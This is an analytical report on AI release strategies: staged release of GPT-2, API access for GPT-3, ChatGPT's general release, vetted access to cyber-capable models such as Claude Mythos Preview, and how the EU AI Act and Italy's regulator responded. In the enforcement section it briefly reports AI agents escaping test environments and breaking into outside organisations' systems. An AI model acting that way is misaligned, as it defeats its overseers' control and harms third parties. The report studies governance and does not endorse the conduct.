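# Wide public release versus staged and credentialed access to AI systems: what each teaches regulators and users

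## The two approaches and the terms they use

A company that finishes training an AI model has to decide who may use it, in what form and how soon. Some people argue for releasing AI systems widely and teaching the public to use them, because a society regulates a technology better after it has experience using it. Others argue that a capability that can also do serious harm should go first to small groups, or only to people whose identity and purpose have been checked.

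The choice is hardest when a finished model can both find flaws in software and exploit them. This is a dual-use capability, meaning one that can serve both protective and harmful ends, since a program's owner and a thief could use the same model to find the same flaw. Anthropic, an American AI developer, faced the choice in spring 2026 with a model named Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. The model's skill at turning flaws into complete attacks worried the company's testers most, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).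 Anthropic decided against general release, which means making a system available without vetting to anyone who signs up or pays. It gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

A week later, its competitor OpenAI published *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which offered looser safeguards to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and a specially trained model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to those who passed further checks. OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) called Anthropic's rollout the more restrictive of the two. That is fair, but GPT-5.4-Cyber also went first to a limited set of vetted users, and Anthropic says its goal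 is to let its users deploy Mythos-class models at scale. The companies disagree about how many people to admit at each step and who should choose them.

### From closed to open

The terms "open" and "closed" are too coarse to describe release choices like these. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases from 2018 to 2022 into six levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
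|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | The system in steps, with time between them | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A page or app for sending requests to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| API | A channel through which their own software can query the model | GPT-3 at its launch |
| Downloadable | The model's weights | Meta's OPT-175B |
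| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

Weights are the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Further down the table, outsiders can study more and the developer can control less. A developer that hosts its model can close an account. It can also run a misuse classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks or reroutes the dangerous ones. Somebody who has downloaded the weights can leave the classifier out. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes a model from a system, which is the model together with its filters, interface and other surrounding parts. Much of what people call a model's safety is a property of the whole system.

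The gradient describes what a developer makes available, but who can use a system also depends on its cost, technical usability and usefulness for the task or language at hand, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Release*. The paper reports that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before buying any servers. GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI did not release, cost $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input, with no hardware to buy. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) argues that a closed model with a simple chat window can reach a mass audience while an open one goes unused. That audience includes people with bad intentions. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, similarly complains in the foreword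 to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, that an open licence does little for people when the data, computing power and expertise are elsewhere.

In an argument about what society learns, "wide release" usually has to mean offering a cheap hosted product rather than publishing the model's weights, which carries different risks.

### Time, person and form

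The gradient also confusingly lists staged release as a level, although it is a schedule that can end at any level. GPT-2, for example, began as a staged release and ended as a download. It helps to ask separately when people get a system, which people get it, and what they get.

Staged release restricts access by time. A developer releases a system in steps, to more people or in stronger versions, and learns from each step before taking the next. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four sizes of the model over nine months. The term has since become vaguer. According to *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it has no precise definition for models that outsiders can reach only through an API, and means roughly "narrowly at first". OpenAI's term is iterative deployment, the public release of successive systems so that developers and society learn from use. The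 company has also used this term more loosely, for the limited release of GPT-5.4-Cyber.

Credentialed access restricts use by person, based on proof of identity, profession, employer or purpose. Tiered access is credentialed access with several levels, each offering more capability after stricter checks. Anthropic moved to three such tiers for security work in October 2026. Solaiman calls restriction by person "gating" and treats it as separate from the choice between hosting a model and letting people download it. Users let others in by sharing passwords and screens, but gating still makes access harder.

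Structured access restricts the form in which people get a model, letting them use it through a controlled interface without ever holding a copy. The researcher Toby Shevlane made the best-known case for this arrangement. Its great advantage is that the developer can withdraw access, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model.

A release can combine all of these, but one failure may then undo the rest. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, which ended the planned schedule.

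### The argument for wide release

Stated as a chain, the argument runs like this:

1. A developer gives everyone access.
2. Large numbers of people use the system, often in ways the developer did not plan.
3. They gain experience of what it does well and where it fails.
4. They make informed demands of companies and legislators.
5. Legislators and regulators write better rules.

The early steps have some support. Solaiman points out that some effects of a system cannot show up before deployment because they arise from what people do with it. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, list educating people and equipping supervisory authorities among the reasons for openness, although they mean access to a system's components more than access to a chat window. The third step has weaker support, because hours of use are not the same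 as user competence, the measured ability to get good results from an AI system and to notice when it is wrong. Researchers can test part of this competence with an uplift trial, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system.

The last step, from knowing about a harm to making a rule, is the most doubtful. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why it often fails. The benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to come later and be spread across many people. By the time the harms are plain, firms and customers have an interest in continuing to sell and use the product. A public with long experience of a product may therefore know exactly what is wrong with it and still not want it regulated.

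The same article contains a decent reply, which is that regulation lags and then often catches up. For example, Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. But this counts as success only if the damage done in the meantime is bearable and reversible. Giving access only to regulators is a less risky way to teach them some of what they need. General release is worth its risks only if it teaches regulators things that a private test could not.

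### The argument for restricted access first

The rival chain has a different order:

1. A developer checks who applicants are and what they want the model for.
2. Those it approves use the model for limited work.
3. The developer observes what the model can do and how people try to misuse it.
4. Users repair the weaknesses they find, and the developer builds safeguards.
5. The developer releases the model more widely.

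Here the fourth step is the most doubtful because it has a deadline. The scheme depends on a head start, the period when vetted defenders have a capability that attackers lack, and repairs need to be finished before it ends. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) shows how slow repair can be. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to slow down. The count is somewhat unfair to the project, since the usual 90-day repair period had barely begun and some patches appear without announcement. Still, Anthropic called the shortage of capacity "a genuine problem" and expected many other companies to have equally capable models soon.

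The same update contains a figure that favours wider access. In three weeks, business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, had patched more than 2,100 flaws. Those flaws may have been less serious, and Anthropic attributes the figure to businesses repairing their own code. If repair is the bottleneck, giving a decent tool to everyone who owns code may get more flaws fixed than giving an excellent one to a few.

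Two other steps are doubtful. Observing vetted users shows only how vetted users behave, so watching fifty security teams reveals nothing about how teenagers treat a chatbot. And nothing obliges a developer to take the fifth step, so a private company is left deciding who gets a powerful tool. The value of restricting access depends on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible.

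### Collingridge's dilemma

Both chains are attempts to get around a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling quote his statement of it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018): people can control a technology in its early stages, but they don't yet know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Once the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Evgeny Morozov quotes a neater version in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), which begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

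Collingridge's example was the motor car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could still have changed how cars were built and used, but they could not have predicted smog or leaded petrol. By the time they could see the smog, other technologies had grown up around the car, and changing the car meant changing them too.

Wide release reveals the consequences of an AI system sooner, but it also lets people and firms come to depend on the system. Restricted access extends the period in which changes are easy to make, though regulators and users see less of the consequences during that time.

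Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it at little expense. He did not think better prediction would help much. Genus and Stirling complain that writers who cite the dilemma neglect much of his other work, such as his advice to keep several technical options open. By Collingridge's standard, a hosted model is better than published weights, whoever the users are. Croy reasonably objects that keeping decisions correctable takes money and causes delay, and that nobody can judge how much correctability is worthwhile without some prediction of how bad the mistakes will be. He thinks most technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late.

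*Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies have done best with risks whose mechanism is familiar, even when the technology is new, and worse with risks that depend on how people respond to the technology. AI seems to pose both kinds. Breaking into computers through software flaws is a familiar mechanism, so a developer can test for the danger before release. The effect of chatbots on schoolwork depends on how pupils and teachers respond, so a developer can learn rather little about it in the laboratory. If this is right, the case for restricting access is stronger for the first kind of risk, and the case for wide release is stronger for the second.

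### Five questions for each case

Releases between 2019 and late 2026 put both chains to the test, and five questions make them comparable.

- What did developers learn that they had not known before release?
- What did regulators learn, and did any rule change as a result?
- What did users learn?
- Who was harmed, and who was shut out?
- How long did any head start last?

The second question has two parts because a regulator who understands a harm but cannot act on it has solved only half of the Collingridge dilemma. For users, the relevant evidence is measured competence, since popularity proves little. The fourth question compares the harm from misuse with the harm from withholding access. Victims of misuse are often visible, but defenders who never got access and whose systems stayed vulnerable rarely appear in statistics.

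A head start begins when vetted users get the capability and ends when attackers can get something comparable, whether from a rival's product, a downloadable model or a theft. It may begin well before the public hears of the capability. For example, some of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April. The end date is usually much harder to establish.

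## GPT-2 and GPT-3: the first staged releases, 2019 to 2021

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. The company had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 was weak by later standards. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that it wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and sometimes described fires burning under water. But it could stay coherent for a page or more.

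OpenAI feared that people would use the full GPT-2 model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). It published a much smaller version instead, calling this an "experiment in responsible disclosure" and adding that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped to keep their number small at first and give the field time to discuss what such models would do.

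Many academic researchers were unimpressed. Some critics called the danger overblown, and others suspected a publicity stunt (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

### Four sizes in nine months

In its February announcement, OpenAI gave no release schedule and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted staged release in May, when it published the second of what became four model sizes. A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights, and larger models usually produce better text.

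| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | A six-month review and a template contract for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text and a summary of the model's known problems |

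In May OpenAI also began sharing the two largest sizes privately, and by August it had four research partners. Cornell University studied whether people believe generated news. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) tested what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise text from versions of GPT-2 retrained on specialised subjects.

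*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's full report on the experiment, describes a sharing agreement that included a 30-day review before a partner published its findings. Under this agreement, OpenAI chose its own examiners and saw their results first. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, suggests having a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it if they publish something unflattering.

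### What OpenAI and its partners found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell asked people to judge the credibility of news articles. In results that OpenAI cited in August, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples to imitate how a disinformation team would work, so the 72% figure reflects human selection as well as GPT-2's writing.

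Cornell researchers also compared the model's sizes, with 200 respondents for each. On a ten-point scale of credibility, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model, since the 774-million version was already public. This argument from marginal risk is sound but limited, because each release lowers the apparent risk of the next, and a developer could reach a dangerous model by steps that all look small. Readers may also find an article credible without changing their minds because of it.

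The detector was a second language model that OpenAI trained to tell GPT-2's writing from ordinary web text. It caught about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of every million posts on a website, and the detector also classified 95% of the human posts correctly, it would catch 9,500 of GPT-2's posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. About five in six flagged posts would be human. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag 990 human posts, fewer than one in ten of all those flagged. Accuracy also depended on how GPT-2 chose each next word, and it dropped when somebody retrained GPT-2 on new material. Publishing the detector helped researchers, but it also let adversaries practise evading it.

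CTEC retrained GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that the resulting models could produce propaganda for them. When OpenAI looked for actual misuse, it found people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or cases. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

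Public release revealed some things that no partner was studying. The product DeepTabNine used GPT-2 to complete computer code, a benefit OpenAI had not predicted in February. Legislators seem to have gained less. OpenAI testified in Congress in June about synthetic media, including text, but its accounts of the experiment mention no resulting rule. In its February announcement, OpenAI had urged governments to monitor the capabilities and spread of such systems. In *Import AI 375* (2024), Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, still supported that recommendation but doubted much of the rest.

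### How replication undercut the delay

The delay worked only as long as nobody else published an equivalent model. In August, soon after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling published a replica of the full model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. On most tests their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that the dataset was still being downloaded close to 500,000 times a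 month.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large.

This made the head start very short. OpenAI's partners received the full model in May at the earliest, and about three months later anyone could download a near equivalent. Solaiman writes that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. The final round of findings appeared in November, after the near equivalent was public.

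Several developers followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, held back a large version of GPT-2, AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own text generator, and Grover's developers at first kept their larger models private. OpenAI concluded that coordination is "difficult, but possible". Clark suspects that the slow release provoked people into building copies to prove OpenAI wrong, and he counts Grover among those copies. Both accounts may be right, since a single group that publishes its model can undo the restraint of all the others. Even if every group had held back, the restraint would not have worked for long, because training costs fell quickly. Clark roughly estimates that a model that cost at most $100,000 to train in 2019 cost no more than $500 in 2024.

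### GPT-3 and the case for structured access

OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private. It began offering access through an API in June 2020, and later through a web page. Users needed the company's approval, as did developers who wanted to build products on the model. OpenAI chose this arrangement partly for commercial reasons and partly because it worried about disinformation.

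*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that developers can let people use a model without giving them a copy, and uses GPT-3 as an early example. With GPT-2, OpenAI released the model file itself. Shrinking the model made it worse at every task, including harmless ones, and did not stop people from altering it. Shevlane therefore classes GPT-2 as "selective disclosure", or choosing what information to publish. He thinks this suits dual-use technology badly because people end up knowing either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it for anything. For example, Microsoft worried that its chatbot DialoGPT gave offensive replies, so it published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but determined users could find substitute code online.

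A provider that offers a model through an interface can set rules and enforce them. OpenAI treated some uses of GPT-3 as generally safe, such as extracting keywords, and forbade others, such as spam. It judged more sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It could monitor what people sent to the model, block those who broke the rules, and change the rules later. A provider can also cap the number of requests, which makes it harder for someone to train a copy on the model's answers. In its 2021 documentation, OpenAI discouraged developers from building open-ended chatbots, though it would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions. OpenAI released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT, the following year.

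Outside researchers under this arrangement cannot examine the weights, retrain the model freely or trace how its inner parts produce an answer. Shevlane thinks better interfaces could restore some of this access. For instance, a researcher could send the developer an analysis program to run on the model, or the developer could give approved researchers deeper access. Both ideas are useful, but researchers would still need the developer's permission to check its work. Regulators have a similar problem, because the developer holds the records of how people use the model.

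One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer's hands. Shevlane replies that governments could set the terms, as they do for shops that sell alcohol. Shevlane argues that publishing a model leaves people free to use it but gives them no say over how others use it. Shevlane also doubts that wide availability helps less powerful people, since an employee cannot turn a workplace surveillance system on the boss. This point is weak for a text generator, which people can use without any authority over others. The reply about governments is stronger, but it describes a possible arrangement, whereas OpenAI itself wrote the rules for GPT-3.

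### The argument over GPT-2 in 2025

In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, developers had to practise by treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI wrote that it had done with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress, in which developers learn how to make the next system safe by deploying the current one.

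Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release, objected. Nolan quotes Brundage's reply that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. Brundage wrote that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden leap. Brundage also feared that the new account would shift the burden of proof, so that anyone who wanted to delay a release would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

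The 2019 announcement mostly supports Brundage. It gives deceptive, biased and abusive text as the reason for caution and does not mention a leap to AGI. It also presents the decision partly as practice for handling later, more worrying models, which gives OpenAI's version some support. But "100% consistent" is too strong, because OpenAI adopted the schedule three months after it first withheld the model and could not directly see what people did with the copies they downloaded.

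In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends OpenAI's caution, arguing that a developer should test a new model while it can still turn the model off, and that OpenAI did this. OpenAI could turn off GPT-3, but with GPT-2 it could only hold back the next size, not recall one it had already published.

The absence of observed harm before November 2019 proves little, because OpenAI was still withholding the full model and a careful spammer would have left few traces. The later years are more informative, because anyone could download the full model by then and the delay was no longer preventing anything. Clark writes that all the misuses OpenAI had listed eventually happened, but mostly with much better models, and at scale only after simple interfaces made them easy. In Clark's view, the most disruptive use so far was mass-producing low-grade text to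 make money online, which OpenAI had not listed. This is decent evidence that GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI feared.

The harmless outcome of GPT-2's release is poor evidence that the caution was a mistake. If a new model has a one-in-twenty chance of causing serious harm, a delay will look unnecessary nineteen times out of twenty and may still be justified. This delay had fairly small drawbacks. Researchers waited nine months for the full model, with smaller versions to work on in the meantime, and some spent money duplicating it. But one harmless outcome isn't enough to tell whether the chance of harm was one in twenty or one in twenty thousand. Experiments before the announcement might have narrowed that range, and Clark concedes that OpenAI ran too few of them. For example, OpenAI warned that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others but had not tested whether the model could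 do it.

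## ChatGPT: what general release taught regulators

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, free to anyone who opened an account. It had vetted users when it introduced GPT-3, but it did not vet them this time. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) cites an estimate that the chatbot had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. If societies learn how to regulate a technology by using it widely, regulators should have learned a great deal from this release.

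### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

Three months after the launch, OpenAI explained its approach in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It said planning without experience was hard because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. The company preferred to deploy a series of gradually more powerful systems. It expected this to let people and policymakers see the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, and to give them time to adapt the economy and "put regulation in place" while the stakes were fairly low. Developers would also less often have only one chance to get a powerful system right.

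Experience with one AI system helps make the next one safe only if the two are alike. OpenAI concedes in its 2025 account of its safety philosophy that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive".

Both documents allow for an end to the policy. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that the balance between benefits and drawbacks of deployment "could shift", for example if releases empowered malicious people or accelerated an unsafe race, and that it would then "significantly change" its plans. In 2025 it mentioned limiting a dangerous model to trusted users, or releasing only things the model had made. Neither document gives a threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how close OpenAI thinks it is to ending the policy.

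In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI said that AI of roughly the current ability "should diffuse everywhere" and that most uses of it needed minimal additional regulation. It made an exception for superintelligence, saying that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to control them. The call for minimal regulation fits poorly with the 2023 argument that public use would give legislators time to write rules. OpenAI may have learned from three years of deployment that few new rules were necessary, but it also has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

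Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues for early release and iteration of companies' safety policies, which is different from releasing models early. One such policy is a promise to add certain safeguards if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. Nuclear regulators can estimate the chance of reactor core damage because they know which accidents they are looking for. Nobody can make such estimates for AI yet, and Karnofsky thinks mature methods could easily take decades. Karnofsky therefore wants companies to publish rough commitments now, find out where they fail and revise them often. Karnofsky discloses being married to Anthropic's president and, through the marriage, having a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

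This version of the argument is easier to defend than OpenAI's. A company can revise a vague policy before much depends on it, but users are exposed to a flawed model the day it is released. Karnofsky also points out that governments cannot iterate as companies do, because every change to a law starts another political fight. This weakens OpenAI's argument, which depends on legislators keeping up with a series of releases.

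### Objections from outside the company

A company selling AI would want to practice iterative deployment anyway, so OpenAI's belief in the argument for it is weak evidence. The argument could still be right. Decisions against the company's commercial interest are more informative, and its later restriction of GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users is a modest example.

Another objection is that each release speeds up the race between developers. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI's argument depends on the company's ability to control how quickly society encounters new systems. If a release makes competitors hurry, the public gains experience sooner but has less time to apply that experience before the next system arrives.

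A third complaint is about consent. In The Hill's *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi imagines a drug company announcing that "gradual iterative deployment" is the best way to deal with its drug's known safety problems. Mizrahi argues that nobody would accept this, because drug companies must first test their products on informed volunteers. The comparison is a good one, but it also supports part of OpenAI's case. Companies keep studying drugs after approval because trials are too small to reveal every side effect. Medicine therefore combines staged release with learning from general use, and regulators decide when a product moves from one to the other. No regulator made that decision for ChatGPT. Its users at least chose to try it, but it can also harm people who didn't, for example by inventing a criminal record for them.

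### The AI Act before and after November 2022

The European Union was halfway through writing its AI Act when ChatGPT appeared, so we can compare drafts from before and after the release. The European Commission proposes EU laws. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament then each adopt a position and negotiate a common text.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
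|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No separate rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft in the Council | Exempt, unless combined with a high-risk use |
| May 2022 | French draft in the Council | Some duties for systems that could serve high-risk uses |
| **30 November 2022** | **ChatGPT's release** | |
| 6 December 2022 | Council's position | Some high-risk duties, with details left for later |
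| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties on the underlying models, written into the Act |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Duties for all general-purpose models, and stricter ones for the most capable |

The Commission's proposal set duties according to what a system was for. Software that screened job applicants would face strict rules that a spam filter would not. A general-purpose model could do both jobs, so it fitted this scheme badly. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Future of Life Institute and other groups pointed out the gap in August 2021. Uuk works for the institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and so has an interest in this account.

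The drafts of the Act mostly support this claim. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes a text under which releasing a general-purpose system would not in itself "trigger any of the requirements or obligations" of the Act. Uuk describes this draft as an early hint that such systems needed their own treatment, but that is a rather generous description of an exemption. However, Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) shows that the French government removed the exemption and proposed duties six months before ChatGPT's release.

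The Council of the EU adopted its position on the AI Act six days after ChatGPT's release, too soon for the chatbot to have had much influence, so the position shows roughly where the law was already heading. Under the Council's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), some of the high-risk duties would apply to general-purpose systems, but only after a consultation, an impact assessment and further legislation.

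Parliament went further in June 2023, placing duties on the developers of foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt for many purposes. Gstrein and colleagues call its text the first to take full account of general-purpose AI. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2023), a note prepared for the final negotiations, tried to merge the two positions. It proposed identifying the most capable models by criteria that included the use of more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations in training and at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The final Act has a lower threshold, presuming that a model is in the stricter category above 10²⁵ operations. Several governments, including those of France and Germany, had challenged Parliament's approach, and the negotiators reached a compromise after 36 hours of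 talks.

Journalists gave ChatGPT much of the credit or blame for the EU's rethinking of its AI rules. *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* (Volpicelli, 2023) reported that the chatbot was sending legislators "back to the drawing board". The Macau Daily Times' reprint of an Associated Press report, *In global rush to regulate AI, Europe set to be trailblazer*, said legislators had been unsure whether they needed to include general-purpose systems, or how to do so. "Then ChatGPT kind of boom, exploded," said Dragos Tudorache, who helped lead Parliament's work on the Act. MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* objected that member states were already debating such systems before ChatGPT's release.

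These accounts are compatible. Specialists found the gap without a mass-market chatbot, and some governments had started to fill it. ChatGPT then made the matter urgent, which probably explains why Parliament wrote duties into the Act instead of leaving them for later. GPT-3 is a rough comparison. OpenAI had been offering it to approved users for ten months when the Commission published a proposal that barely mentioned general-purpose AI. Restricted access may have been enough to inform specialists, but it did not prompt many politicians to act.

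The release seems to have changed regulators' priorities more than their ideas about AI. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises research by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer, who examined parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024. Parliament's basic account of AI, including its belief that coordinated regulation could govern the technology, hardly changed after ChatGPT's release.

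Urgency also made for less careful lawmaking. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, an essay hostile to the Act, relays the views of Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter at the Commission. Mazzini blames the "enormous time pressure" that followed ChatGPT for the decision to attach a new section to a nearly finished law. He thinks a separate, more careful process would have been better. His complaint is reasonable, though it partly reflects a change of mind about the whole project, since he now doubts whether the law should regulate AI technology at all. A popular product gives legislators a lot of experience at once, but it also leads voters to demand action before legislators have understood it.

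### From duties to enforcement

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release. Developers must document their models, inform the firms that build on them, adopt a policy on EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training material. Developers of free and open-source models have only the last two duties, unless the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models, open or closed, must also evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections.

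The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which nearly a thousand interested parties helped to draft. Uuk defends this as a way to update expectations without reopening the law, and the approach resembles what Karnofsky recommended. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act by other means.

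The Commission could not enforce any of these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine models, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official as saying that the Commission's AI Office had 145 staff in July, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety.

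The first serious test of these powers has little to do with public use. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission requested information from both companies in October and was still assessing their replies in early December. Formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers accidents during testing. Legislators who had learned about AI from a public chatbot wrote a law mostly about products on the market. General release could not have taught them much about what happens inside a laboratory.

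Regulators have acted faster on a harm with visible victims. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission opened an investigation of the social network X in January 2026, after sexualised images made by people using its AI tool Grok appeared there. A ban on AI systems that generate such images without the subject's consent took effect on 2 December. The scandal probably hastened the ban. The amendments that introduced it also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and, for some products, August 2028, so experience with AI does not always lead to stricter or earlier rules.

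### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted much faster than EU legislators because it could use an existing law. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, it issued an emergency order under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to stop OpenAI processing Italians' personal data. A fault ten days earlier had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante also objected that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people and had no age check, although OpenAI intended it for people over 13, as Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) recounts.

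OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In April the authority offered to suspend its order if the company met a list of conditions by the end of the month, according to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*. OpenAI expanded its privacy notices, let people object to the use of their data in training and added an age check for Italian users. The service returned on 28 April. Losing ChatGPT for about four weeks hurt Italians who relied on it, but that loss was small compared with the changes OpenAI made.

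In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI after finding that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported. The regulator also ordered a six-month public information campaign. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) uses the phrase "One Fine, Zero Survivors" to sum up Europe's record on generative AI up to then.

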